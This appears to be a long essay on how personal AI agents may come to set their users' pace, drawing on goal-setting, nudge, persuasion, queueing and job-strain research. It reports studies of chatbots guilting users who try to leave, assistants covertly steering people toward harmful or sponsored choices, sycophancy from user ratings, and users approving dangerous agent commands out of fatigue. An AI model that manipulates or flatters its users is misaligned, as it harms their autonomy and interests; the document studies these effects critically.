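*Goal setting and raising the bar* (Van Lent and Souverijn, 2020) reports a field experiment in Rotterdam with 1,092 first-year students, each of whom had an older student as a mentor. Some mentors, chosen at random, asked their students to name the grade they wanted in microeconomics. Others did the same and were also told to suggest aiming a point higher if the goal looked attainable. The rest held their meetings as usual.

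Students whose mentors only asked them for a goal scored 0.18 points higher than the control group on a ten-point scale, or 9.5% of a standard deviation. Students whose mentors were supposed to push for a higher goal did no better than the control group. Van Lent and Souverijn suggest that students may feel less committed to a goal once somebody else has tried to raise it. Half of the students whose mentors did challenge them refused the higher goal. A user whose agent proposes another 5% every Monday is in much the same position as the students who were challenged.

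The evidence for the 0.18-point gain is weak. Van Lent and Souverijn had calculated that their sample could reliably detect only effects of about 0.30 or more, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared it with the results of reshuffled group assignments (*p* = 0.22). Other trials have had mixed results. *Reflective Goal-setting Improves Academic Performance in Teacher and Business Education* reports a randomised trial of 1,134 first-year students in which those who did a goal-setting exercise earned significantly more course credits, but an earlier large experiment had found no effect.

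The Rotterdam students were taking a second course at the same time, and setting a goal for microeconomics did not lower their grades in the second course. This counts against the fear that a target always takes effort from other work. It only partly answers Holmstrom and Milgrom, however, because the second course was also graded, while nobody grades the translator's checking.

Exercise apps are closer to a personal agent than university mentors are, and adding goals to them has had mixed results. *Unraveling Mobile Health Exercise Interventions for Adults*, a review, found three studies that tested whether goals made an app more effective, and goals helped in two of the seven comparisons. Goals tailored to the person generally worked, while generic ones did not. But in a study that lasted only one week, a tailored goal just 10% above people's existing activity was no better than no goal.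 In another study, people set their own exercise goals with help from a coaching system, and after 48 weeks they were no more active than people without goals.

Planning may help the translator more than counting her words. *Making Specific Plan Improves Physical Activity and Healthy Eating*, a meta-analysis of studies of patients with chronic conditions, found that deciding in advance when and how to act increased physical activity by 0.24 standard deviations on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* found a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations for a related method, in which people picture the outcome they want and the main obstacle to it, then plan how to respond when the obstacle appears. Both effects are larger than the gain from a grade goal in Rotterdam, although the people and outcomes differ too much for a strict comparison. The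 translator's agent did something similar when it blocked out her mornings, which doesn't require a word count.

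## Nudges and the interests behind them

The translator could have ignored the eleven o'clock message, but she moved her lunch. A nudge is a prompt, default or framing that steers a choice without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Ride-hailing companies have used nudges heavily because they need enough cars on the road and their drivers can go home whenever they like.

### Keeping drivers on the road

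*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) reports a nine-month study of how Uber influenced drivers it did not formally employ. Rosenblat and Stark followed drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers. Uber promoted the work as free and flexible, but it also messaged drivers about busy periods it expected. If drivers tried to log off, the app might show a message saying that demand nearby was very high and encouraging them to keep driving. Drivers could do little to check this, because only Uber could see how many passengers were waiting and how many other drivers were on their way. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that much of Uber's control came from this gap in information. Their evidence cannot show how often a message changed a driver's mind.

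Another message used an arbitrary earnings target. In the New York Times article *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*, Scheiber (2017) described a screen telling a driver who wanted to stop that he was $10 away from making $330. The driver had not chosen that figure, and the next fare was worth no more than the last one, but stopping now meant falling short of the target.

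Uber also sent drivers their next trip before the current one had ended. Scheiber compared this to Netflix, which starts the next episode unless the viewer intervenes. Drivers complained that they had no time to go to the toilet, and Uber added a pause button. A spokesman said the company did encourage people to drive more, but any driver could stop work at the tap of a button.

Records of drivers' hours suggest that the queue may matter more than the target. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri (2023), in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers*, analysed data from a ride-hailing company. Drivers tended to work less once they had reached an income goal, the habit that the $330 message exploits. Inertia was a stronger pattern, meaning that the longer drivers had already been working, the more likely they were to continue. A queued trip removes the pause in which they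 might have stopped. However, the study did not test the queue, and some of the inertia may only reflect that some drivers had planned a long day.

Time-limited bonuses are partly ordinary pay, so they are not pure nudges. Suppose a driver earns about $12 a trip and will get an extra $60 if she completes 40 trips by Sunday night. Her first trip of the week pays $12 and brings the bonus slightly closer. If she has done 39 by Sunday evening, the last trip is worth about $72. The company would pay the same for 40 trips if it spread the bonus across them, but paying it all at the end makes her least willing to stop when she is probably most tired.

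In 2013, according to Scheiber, Lyft tested whether wording alone could change when drivers worked. Its consultants told one group of new drivers how much more they would earn by moving from a slow period, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. They told another group how much they were losing by staying with the slow period. The sums were the same, but drivers who got the second message moved more hours to the busy periods. Lyft decided not to use it.

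Many drivers still say they like the work. Cameron (2024) examined why in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job*, a seven-year qualitative study of ride-hailing in which she interviewed drivers and worked as one. She found that the software splits the job into many small decisions, such as whether to accept a trip or head for a particular area. Drivers therefore choose constantly, but only among the options on the screen.

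Some drivers mostly followed the app's nudges, while others tried to game the app by manipulating its inputs. Both groups came to see themselves as skilled and making their own decisions, and both put effort into work that served the company. Cameron calls this consent, as Burawoy did in his factory study. In her view, the steady supply of small choices can hide larger matters that drivers have no say in, such as how the company sets their pay.

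Of the findings about drivers, this one may apply best to personal agents, because it does not depend on fear of dismissal. The translator also approved every step, but the agent never asked whether she still wanted 4,000 euros a month. Unlike a driver, she can raise that question herself, and the agent will act on her answer.

Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 workers on Indian ride-hailing, delivery and home services platforms, along with 21 other people with a stake in the industry. Many of the workers had never heard the term "AI". They often saw the app as a tool of control and thought people at the company made the decisions its algorithms were making. Some suspected that the app gave more orders to those who worked longer hours or had only just joined. A worker who believes that longer hours bring more orders has a reason to stay online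 even if the app never prompts him to.

The other interviewees described what they saw as manipulation of incentives, and "income obfuscation", meaning that workers cannot easily tell what they are earning or why. Some apps show earnings in real time, but companies also changed rates unilaterally, and penalties could wipe out a week's income. Kumar and Narayanan propose a public catalogue of harmful designs that would include "false urgency", which means pressing people to act quickly without good reason. The interviews record the perceptions of a small group, and one of the two researchers used to work for an Indian platform. The workers also often took the work because they had few alternatives, which makes a prompt from the app harder to ignore than one from a dot.

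### How strong nudges are

Estimates of the average nudge's effect differ by a factor of about ten. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch, 2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies, covering about two million people, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something without a nudge, an effect of that size would raise the share to about two thirds. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as making one option the default, worked better than giving people information or reminders.

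That average may overstate how well nudges work, because a trial that finds a large effect is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of this bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. In the group where half would act anyway, an effect of 0.04 would add about two people in every hundred.

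The title overstates the result a little, because the corrected data fit a tiny average effect about as well as they fit no effect. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run. These units test small changes to letters, emails and forms for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17% to 19%. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and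 most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

The government figure is probably the best starting estimate for the effect of an ordinary reminder, because it includes all the failed trials. It is less useful for defaults, which the nudge units rarely tested but a personal agent sets all the time. When the agent blocks out the translator's mornings, for example, they stay blocked unless she acts.

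A government letter also arrives once, whereas an agent can send a prompt every few hours. If five prompts a day each raised the chance of some action by 1.4 percentage points, they would produce about 25 extra actions a year. This assumes that the hundredth prompt works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Klasnja and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, a trial of an app called HeartSteps. For six weeks, the app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send users a suggestion suited to their circumstances, such as the weather and the time of day. A suggestion to go for a walk increased steps over the next half hour by 24%, or about 59 steps. Suggestions to stand up and move had no detectable effect, and the prompts' benefit shrank as the weeks passed.

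### What a personal agent adds

Uber knew where a driver was and what he had earned that day. The translator's agent also knows that her friend has already postponed lunch twice, that a client was curt with her on Monday, and that her rent is due on Friday. It could probably guess from the tone of her messages when she was anxious. It could use all this to decide what to say to her, and it can reply if she objects.

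Experiments on political persuasion provide the best measurements of how much personal knowledge and conversation add to persuasiveness. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of debates, excluding ties. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

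A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found less benefit from personal details. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and tailoring the arguments to the individual made them less than one percentage point more persuasive. Conversation mattered more, as talking with a model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message it had written. Models were also more persuasive when developers had trained them for persuasion or instructed them to include many factual claims, and the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate.

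Neither study gave the model anything like a user's inbox, so the value of intimate knowledge is still unmeasured. Opinions about policy are also easier to change than how someone spends a working day. Agreeing with a chatbot about taxes takes no effort, while the translator had to phone her friend. But the advantage of conversation seems likely to carry over, because an agent, unlike a fixed notification, can reply to an excuse. If the translator writes that she's too tired, it might suggest doing only 100 words, which may be considerate or relentless depending on how often it happens.

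Other experiments have tested assistants that work against the user's interests. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to discuss financial and emotional problems with an AI. Some got a neutral assistant, and others got one with a hidden instruction to push them towards a harmful option. In the financial problems, 62% of those with the manipulative assistant moved towards that option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%, a wider gap. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of proven psychological tactics made no clear difference. The problems were hypothetical, so these figures may overstate the effect when people's own money or friendships are at stake.

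In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), about 2,000 people chose a free e-book to receive, using either a conventional search page or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the model to promote those books, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% of those who used a search page that displayed sponsored books prominently. Most people did not notice the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it. People are easy to influence when they choose one free book among many, because most have no strong preference, and the same is true of many errands they hand to an agent.

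Timing has been studied less, and mostly with programmers. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu and colleagues (2025) had 18 people write code with an assistant that waited for questions and with versions that offered help unasked. The proactive versions made them more efficient but interrupted their work. The interruptions were less of a problem when the assistant showed what it was doing and which part of the code it was working on. A personal agent has a harder task because it must judge when to interrupt throughout the day, including when its user isn't trying to get anything done.

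### Whose interest a prompt serves

In OpenAI's demonstration, a dot suggests dinner to a user who is still working. Such a suggestion can benefit the user, who gets to eat, a provider that takes a cut of the order, and her employer, who gains the half hour she would have spent cooking. The wording would be the same whichever of them the designers had in mind, so the way to find out is to look at what the company measures, how it makes money, and what the agent does when the three parties' interests diverge.

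These products are officially meant to serve the user's interest. The University of Manchester's *AI could rebalance power between people and services* describes research outlining four roles for a personal AI, including a "service organiser" that coordinates everyday tasks and a "protective" system that safeguards its user's interests and flags risks. The researchers argue that such tools must genuinely represent the user, and could then get people fairer treatment from companies and public services. On this view, an agent that interrupts to warn its user about an unfair contract is doing its job, even if the interruption is annoying.

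A BBC reporter's experience with an AI agent shows how unclear the word "protective" can be. The headline of Acento's *Dejé que un agente de IA organizara mi vida* (2026) calls the agent "strangely protective" of him. In another edition of his account, La Nación's *Hizo un experimento periodístico con la IA* (2026), he describes handing his life over to the agent for a month. He hoped it would deal with his paperwork and perhaps help him see more of his family, eat better, exercise and save money. He had it plan his meals for every day of the week. His heart pounded while it filled in a tax form in his name, although he knew he could stop it at any moment. He had wanted to feel like a Zen master, but compared himself to Sméagol, the *Lord of the Rings* character obsessed with a ring that harms him.

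This anecdote about one man who was looking for a story doesn't show how often agents press their users. Protectiveness could mean anything from warning him about a suspicious website to objecting to his plans for the evening. It also need not involve a hidden interest. An agent he had told to help him eat better would have a reason to comment on a takeaway, even if he had since forgotten the instruction.

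People can also put pressure on themselves with an agent's help. Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, reports that her agents emptied her inbox and got her out of the house more. She had expected to spend the time she saved on things she loved, but found herself half-watching television at ten in the evening and asking the agent what discounts she could get. In her account, the agent had made looking for small savings so easy that there was always another one to look for, though it did not urge her to do this.

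A provider's interests include getting people to use the product, buy things through it and renew their subscriptions. The clearest evidence of software acting on the interest in use comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the chatbot answered with a tactic such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity in the chat after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app.

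Like Uber's log-off message, these replies arrived when somebody had decided to stop. A spokesperson for Replika, one of the companies, told Wired that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. The finding shows that a conversational product can come to discourage users from leaving, whether or not anyone designed it to. Dots and Muse are sold for getting things done, so the finding does not show that they behave this way.

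Unprompted messages can serve the same interest. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for a Meta project to train chatbots to message users first, which listed improved "re-engagement and user retention" among its aims. Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages. It said a chatbot would follow up only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous fourteen days, and would not write again if the user ignored the first follow-up. Meta said the messages let people continue exploring topics that interested them. The project predates Muse and involved chatbots that users create on Meta's platforms.

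In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A flat subscription gives the company some reason to mean this, since a subscriber who uses an agent all day costs more to serve and pays no extra. But the company still needs her to renew, and frequent messages from the agent remind her that she has it.

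Training can make a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can also give a thumbs-up to replies that weaken their control over their own decisions.

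The interest in purchases is easier to document, because companies announce their commercial arrangements. Meta plans to take a cut of Muse transactions, so it would earn more when users buy more. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK today* lists OpenAI's British partners for Dots, which include Tesco, John Lewis, OpenTable and the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket. The partnerships are meant to make it easier to run errands, such as checking whether a user could save money on energy, and they may well do so. A partnership is not evidence that a dot favours Tesco, but it gives a user who asks for the cheapest groceries a reason to ask which shops the agent looked at.

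When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not influence the model's answers. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements, but would exclude conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. These promises cover particular products, and outsiders can only partly test them. They could ask an agent for the same item many times and count how often it recommends a partner, but they cannot easily see the prompts it sends to other people.

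When an employer supplies the software, the employer's interests are also involved. In 2020 Microsoft released Productivity Score, which let managers see how much individual employees used its email, chat and other tools. After critics called it surveillance, Microsoft removed employees' names and said the score measured how organisations adopted technology. Its newer dashboards let employers compare how much different groups of staff use Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant. Administrators can also place messages in Microsoft's products to encourage people to use Copilot.

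An employee who gets such a message may find that the assistant saves her an hour. The employer that sent it pays for her licence and wants her to use it, and Microsoft wants the employer to renew. The employer gains if the assistant fills the saved hour with another task, but the employee gains if it suggests that she go home. Microsoft's Viva Insights, a companion product, can reserve time in an employee's calendar for undisturbed work, and Microsoft says that only she can see her personal statistics. That protects her privacy from her manager, but it doesn't show who decided that she should spend a free hour working.

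## Approval queues that set the user's pace

The translator's agent set her pace on purpose, with a daily target and a message at eleven o'clock. An agent can also set the pace without anyone intending it. It can draft a letter in seconds and work on ten at once, but its user must approve each one before it goes out.

Suppose a user asks her agent to find more clients. It writes to publishers, answers their questions and fills in their supplier forms. Every few minutes it needs something from her, such as a decision between two dates, a signature or a photograph of her passport. Each request is reasonable and takes about five minutes, but she gets more of them the faster the agent works.

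### The arithmetic of a queue

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one person dealing with requests in order. They arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and the time each one takes also varies at random. If she can settle *μ* an hour on average, and *μ* is greater than *λ*, the average time from a request's arrival to her decision, including the review itself, is

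*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours

At five minutes each, the translator can settle 12 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time until a request is settled | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of requests rises by less than half, but the wait becomes eight times as long. Irregularity causes all of the queueing. If a request came exactly every seven and a half minutes and took exactly five, none would wait for another. Random requests bunch together, and she can't save quiet minutes for when a bunch arrives. The busier she is, the longer each bunch takes to clear.

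Above 12 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 14 an hour, she would end an eight-hour day with about 16 unanswered. She can review faster, approve requests unread or limit how much the agent does. Approving unread doesn't help with physical tasks, because somebody still has to collect the parcel.

The two-hour figure is a long-run average, so a user who starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits. Twelve requests an hour is probably far more than most people get from a personal agent today. Many agents stop working on a task while they wait for an answer, which keeps the queue from growing forever. But each answer restarts the agent, which soon has another question, so a user who answers quickly gets more questions.

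Researchers who study drone pilots have a formula for this situation. The "fan-out" is the number of machines one person can attend to, and *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, calculates it as

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is the average interval before a machine next needs its operator, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. In the study's pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and replanning a route took about 51 seconds. If an agent needs the translator for five minutes every 20 minutes, her fan-out is four, and running four such agents would leave her no free time.

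OpenAI found that most of its engineers could comfortably manage only three to five sessions with coding agents at once. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and their productivity fell. The company then built a system that gives each task its own agent and lets it run until the task is done. The Decoder reported that the number of code changes some teams accepted rose sixfold in the first three weeks, but this count doesn't measure whether the changes were as good.

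### The orchestration tax

Addy Osmani's *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) describes the same limit from a programmer's point of view. A user can start an agent with one sentence, but somebody must then check its work and reconcile it with the other agents' work. The "orchestration tax", a phrase Osmani credits to fellow conference panellist Richard Seroter, is the gap between what the agents produce and what their user can properly accept.

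Osmani compares the user to the one part of a computer program that cannot run in parallel. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the consequence. If a share *s* of a job needs the user's own judgement and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, the job goes at most

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times faster. If judgement is a quarter of the job, four agents make it about 2.3 times faster and twenty make it about 3.5 times faster. No number of agents can make it more than four times faster.

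The law doesn't account for the effort of switching. Each time Osmani returns to an agent, he has to remember what it was doing and why. In an earlier post, *Your parallel Agent limit*, he also describes "background vigilance", the worry that something is going wrong in a session he hasn't looked at for twenty minutes. He says he feels both more productive with his tools and more tired than ever before.

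He advises running only as many agents as you can review, which for most people is a low single-digit number, and checking several results in one sitting. He also keeps difficult problems for himself. This is one experienced programmer's account, with no measurements, but most of it should apply to anyone who supervises several tasks at once. A personal agent may make this burden harder to notice, because the user sees one assistant in one conversation, however many tasks it is running.

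### Approving without reading

A user with a long queue may have good reasons to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, built a mathematical model of a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and then decides how long to spend on it. Checking is worthwhile only if that chance is above

*θ*/(*κK*)

where *θ* is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, *K* is the cost of an error that gets through, and *κ* measures how quickly checking reduces the risk.

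Suppose an error costs the translator 200 euros and *κ* is 10, so five minutes of checking removes a little over half the risk. On a quiet day her time is worth 20 euros an hour, so she checks any draft with more than a 1% chance of error. On a busy day, an hour of checking delays everything else in the queue and costs her 100 euros. The threshold rises to 5%, and she approves drafts that she would have checked on a quiet day, even if she is neither tired nor careless.

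The model also implies that delegation saves attention only if checking the work, plus repairing missed errors, takes less time on average than doing the task by hand. If a letter takes ten minutes to check and one in five needs an hour of repairs later, the average is 22 minutes per letter. The translator would do better to write the letter herself if she can do it in 20.

Even when AI saves time on average, it can make queues longer. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, but 15% of the AI drafts need more than two hours of repairs. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula puts the average wait before work starts at 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. When tasks arrive so often that a person working by hand can barely keep up, AI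 shortens the wait instead. These results are theoretical and assume a single pool of human attention.

The best measurements of how people handle approval requests come from programmers who use coding agents. These agents ask permission to run commands or change files, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

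According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

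An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic now uses that check by default instead of asking. But the company was making a case for its own product, and the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had little to lose. The people who had seen 50 requests may also have differed from those who had seen few. Users paid much more attention to larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented.

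*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 real reviewers for up to seven months. Each had reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of a person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

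The agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they found that the changes had not become smaller and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were inspecting less. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A growing backlog could explain this, but so could a change in when the agents submitted their work.

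Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do.

Giving an agent more freedom is not always a sign of fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. However, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time. An agent that learns from its user's behaviour could easily misread such approvals. If the translator approves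 fifty letters without reading them, the agent may conclude that she likes how it writes.

Programmers' habits are only a rough guide to hers. She can judge a letter to a publisher more easily than many programmers can judge a line of code, and she will probably receive fewer requests. But programmers can often test their code and undo a mistake, whereas she can't unsend a letter.

### More work, and more tired workers

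People can also fill their own queues. From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed work there two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and interviewed more than 40 employees. ITPro reported that the company offered everyone subscriptions to AI tools but did not require their use.

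In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described three changes. Employees took on work that somebody else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so natural breaks disappeared. They kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

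Individual moments often felt exciting, but when people looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye warned that extra effort can gradually become expected, which pushes people to do still more.

The research is still in progress and covers one company in a fast-moving industry. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused. Unlike the translator, the employees had colleagues and managers whose expectations could rise. Still, nobody had ordered them to send prompts over lunch, which makes this study more relevant to personal agents than most workplace research.

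Bedard, Kropp and colleagues studied tiredness directly in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), surveying 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies in January 2026. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "mental fatigue" from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches.

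*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but those with four or more reported much lower productivity. Of the workers with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

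These findings are self-reported and come from a single point in time. Workers with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired, and exhausted people may be quicker to blame their tools. The wording of the question also presented AI as the cause. Because it covered whether the fatigue had ever happened, the 14% doesn't measure how many people are regularly exhausted. The rate varied by occupation, from 26% in marketing to about 9% among managers, according to ITPro.

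The survey also gives some support to companies selling personal agents, because workers reported less brain fry when AI took over routine or repetitive tasks. An agent that pays a bill without asking is therefore very different from one that sends its user five drafts to compare.

### What happens to the time saved

Agents do remove chores. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach and mother of twins, whose agent booked an appointment with her electric company. She said this saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. The agent also got her $250 back by returning online purchases that she would otherwise have given up on. If each question from the agent took her five minutes to answer, eight questions about the appointment would use up the time it saved.

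Agents can also reduce how much the user has to check. In *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project*, Blake (2026) describes having two agents review each other's code for a month before he looked at it. He felt he spent far less time on reviews than before, though he didn't measure it.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), the largest study of people's time at home, found that they used the time they saved for leisure. It analysed web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because families who adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, the researchers used households' browsing in 2021, before its release, to predict who would benefit from it and adopt it. They estimated that adoption raised leisure browsing to about four and a half times its previous level, while time on productive tasks such as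 education and job searches stayed the same.

An effect that large should be treated with caution. The estimate depends on the assumption that households with different browsing habits in 2021 would otherwise have changed in the same way. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline. However, time spent using ChatGPT was counted as productive time, so the extra leisure did not come from leaving it out. The study could not cover assistants that start tasks by themselves, because ChatGPT in those years mostly responded to questions.

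People who save time by using AI at work often spend it on more work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. They found that AI had no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. But 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks at work. AI also created new tasks, about 35% of which involved reviewing its output or making sure it complied with rules.

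Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers and got a different result. AI reduced their working time by 3.8%, and they spent most of the time saved on leisure during the working day. But *AI and the Extended Workday*, an American study of time diaries, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure, especially where workers had little bargaining power.

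These studies cover different countries and kinds of AI, so no single figure will settle the matter. Their results may differ because the outcome depends on who decides how to use a free hour. An employer has more tasks to assign, while a family at home can watch a film. The translator works for herself, but her agent has her income target of 4,000 euros a month and can always find another publisher to write to.

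Using an agent can also become an activity in itself. Desai quotes Sheel Mohnot, a user of Instinct, who had sent it 677 messages in five days, or about one every seven minutes of a sixteen-hour day. He was delighted with the agent, which had found him a podiatrist and lowered his Comcast bill.

### Pace without a penalty

A queue of requests clearly meets the first of the four conditions for role reversal, because it sets the user's pace and many of her tasks. It may not meet any of the others. The agent doesn't have to check how fast she answers, an ignored request may wait, and she can pause the agent whenever she likes. If the queue meets only the first condition, the user has too much to do, as she might with a full email inbox, but her agent isn't managing her.

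Monitoring would be easy to add, however. An agent that records when it sent each request and when its user answered can already calculate her review rate. It could use that rate to hold back requests when she falls behind, or to send more when she speeds up.

The agent's promises to other people can create the other two conditions, for example if it accepts work assuming a pace of 2,000 words a day. If the user pauses the agent while it is negotiating with eleven publishers, she will have to answer all eleven herself.

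## Health effects of being managed by software

A user with eleven publishers to answer will probably be tired by the evening. Hardly anybody has had a personal agent long enough for us to know whether months of such days could make a user ill. But researchers have followed employees for decades, and their most influential theory is that heavy work does the most harm to people who have little say in how they do it.

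### Demands and control

The theory comes from Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*. An earlier study had found that executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, but its findings could not explain why their job satisfaction differed. Karasek suspected that researchers were overlooking either job demands or decision latitude. Job demands are the pressures of the work, such as too much to do, too little time or conflicting instructions. Decision latitude is a worker's "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day", including the authority to make decisions and the chance to use and develop skills.

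In Karasek's account, demands put people into an energised state, and acting releases the energy. If they cannot act, the energy may remain as mental strain. He cites a 1948 study of restaurant workers, who had the worst symptoms when customers demanded a lot and the workers could not control those demands. He calls the combination of high demands and low latitude "job strain".

| | Low demands | High demands |
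|---|---|---|
| **Low latitude** | Passive job | High-strain job |
| **High latitude** | Low-strain job | Active job |

In Karasek's view, heavy demands are not bad in themselves. He expected people in active jobs to learn new ways of doing things, at work and outside it, and people in passive jobs to become less active in general.

He tested the model on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States. As he had predicted, mental strain was associated with jobs that combined heavy demands with low latitude. He concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more latitude, without necessarily cutting output. He left women out because housework often complicated the relation between their jobs and their mental health. This omission matters here because companies sell personal agents partly as help with housework.

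The model has a weaker and a stronger version, and they disagree about how much it helps a user to be in control. Karasek favoured the weaker one, though he thought his data could not settle the exact form:

strain = demands − latitude

Here two extra points of latitude remove two points of strain, however hard the job is. The stronger version says that low control makes each demand more harmful, which requires multiplication:

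strain = demands × lack of control

Suppose the translator's demands double from 4 to 8. Her strain rises from 0.8 to 1.6 if her lack of control is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 3.2 to 6.4 if it is 0.8. In the stronger version, a user with complete control could take on any workload without harm. In the weaker version, being able to pause the agent lowers the translator's strain, but a heavier workload adds as much strain as it would if she couldn't pause it.

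### Job strain and heart disease

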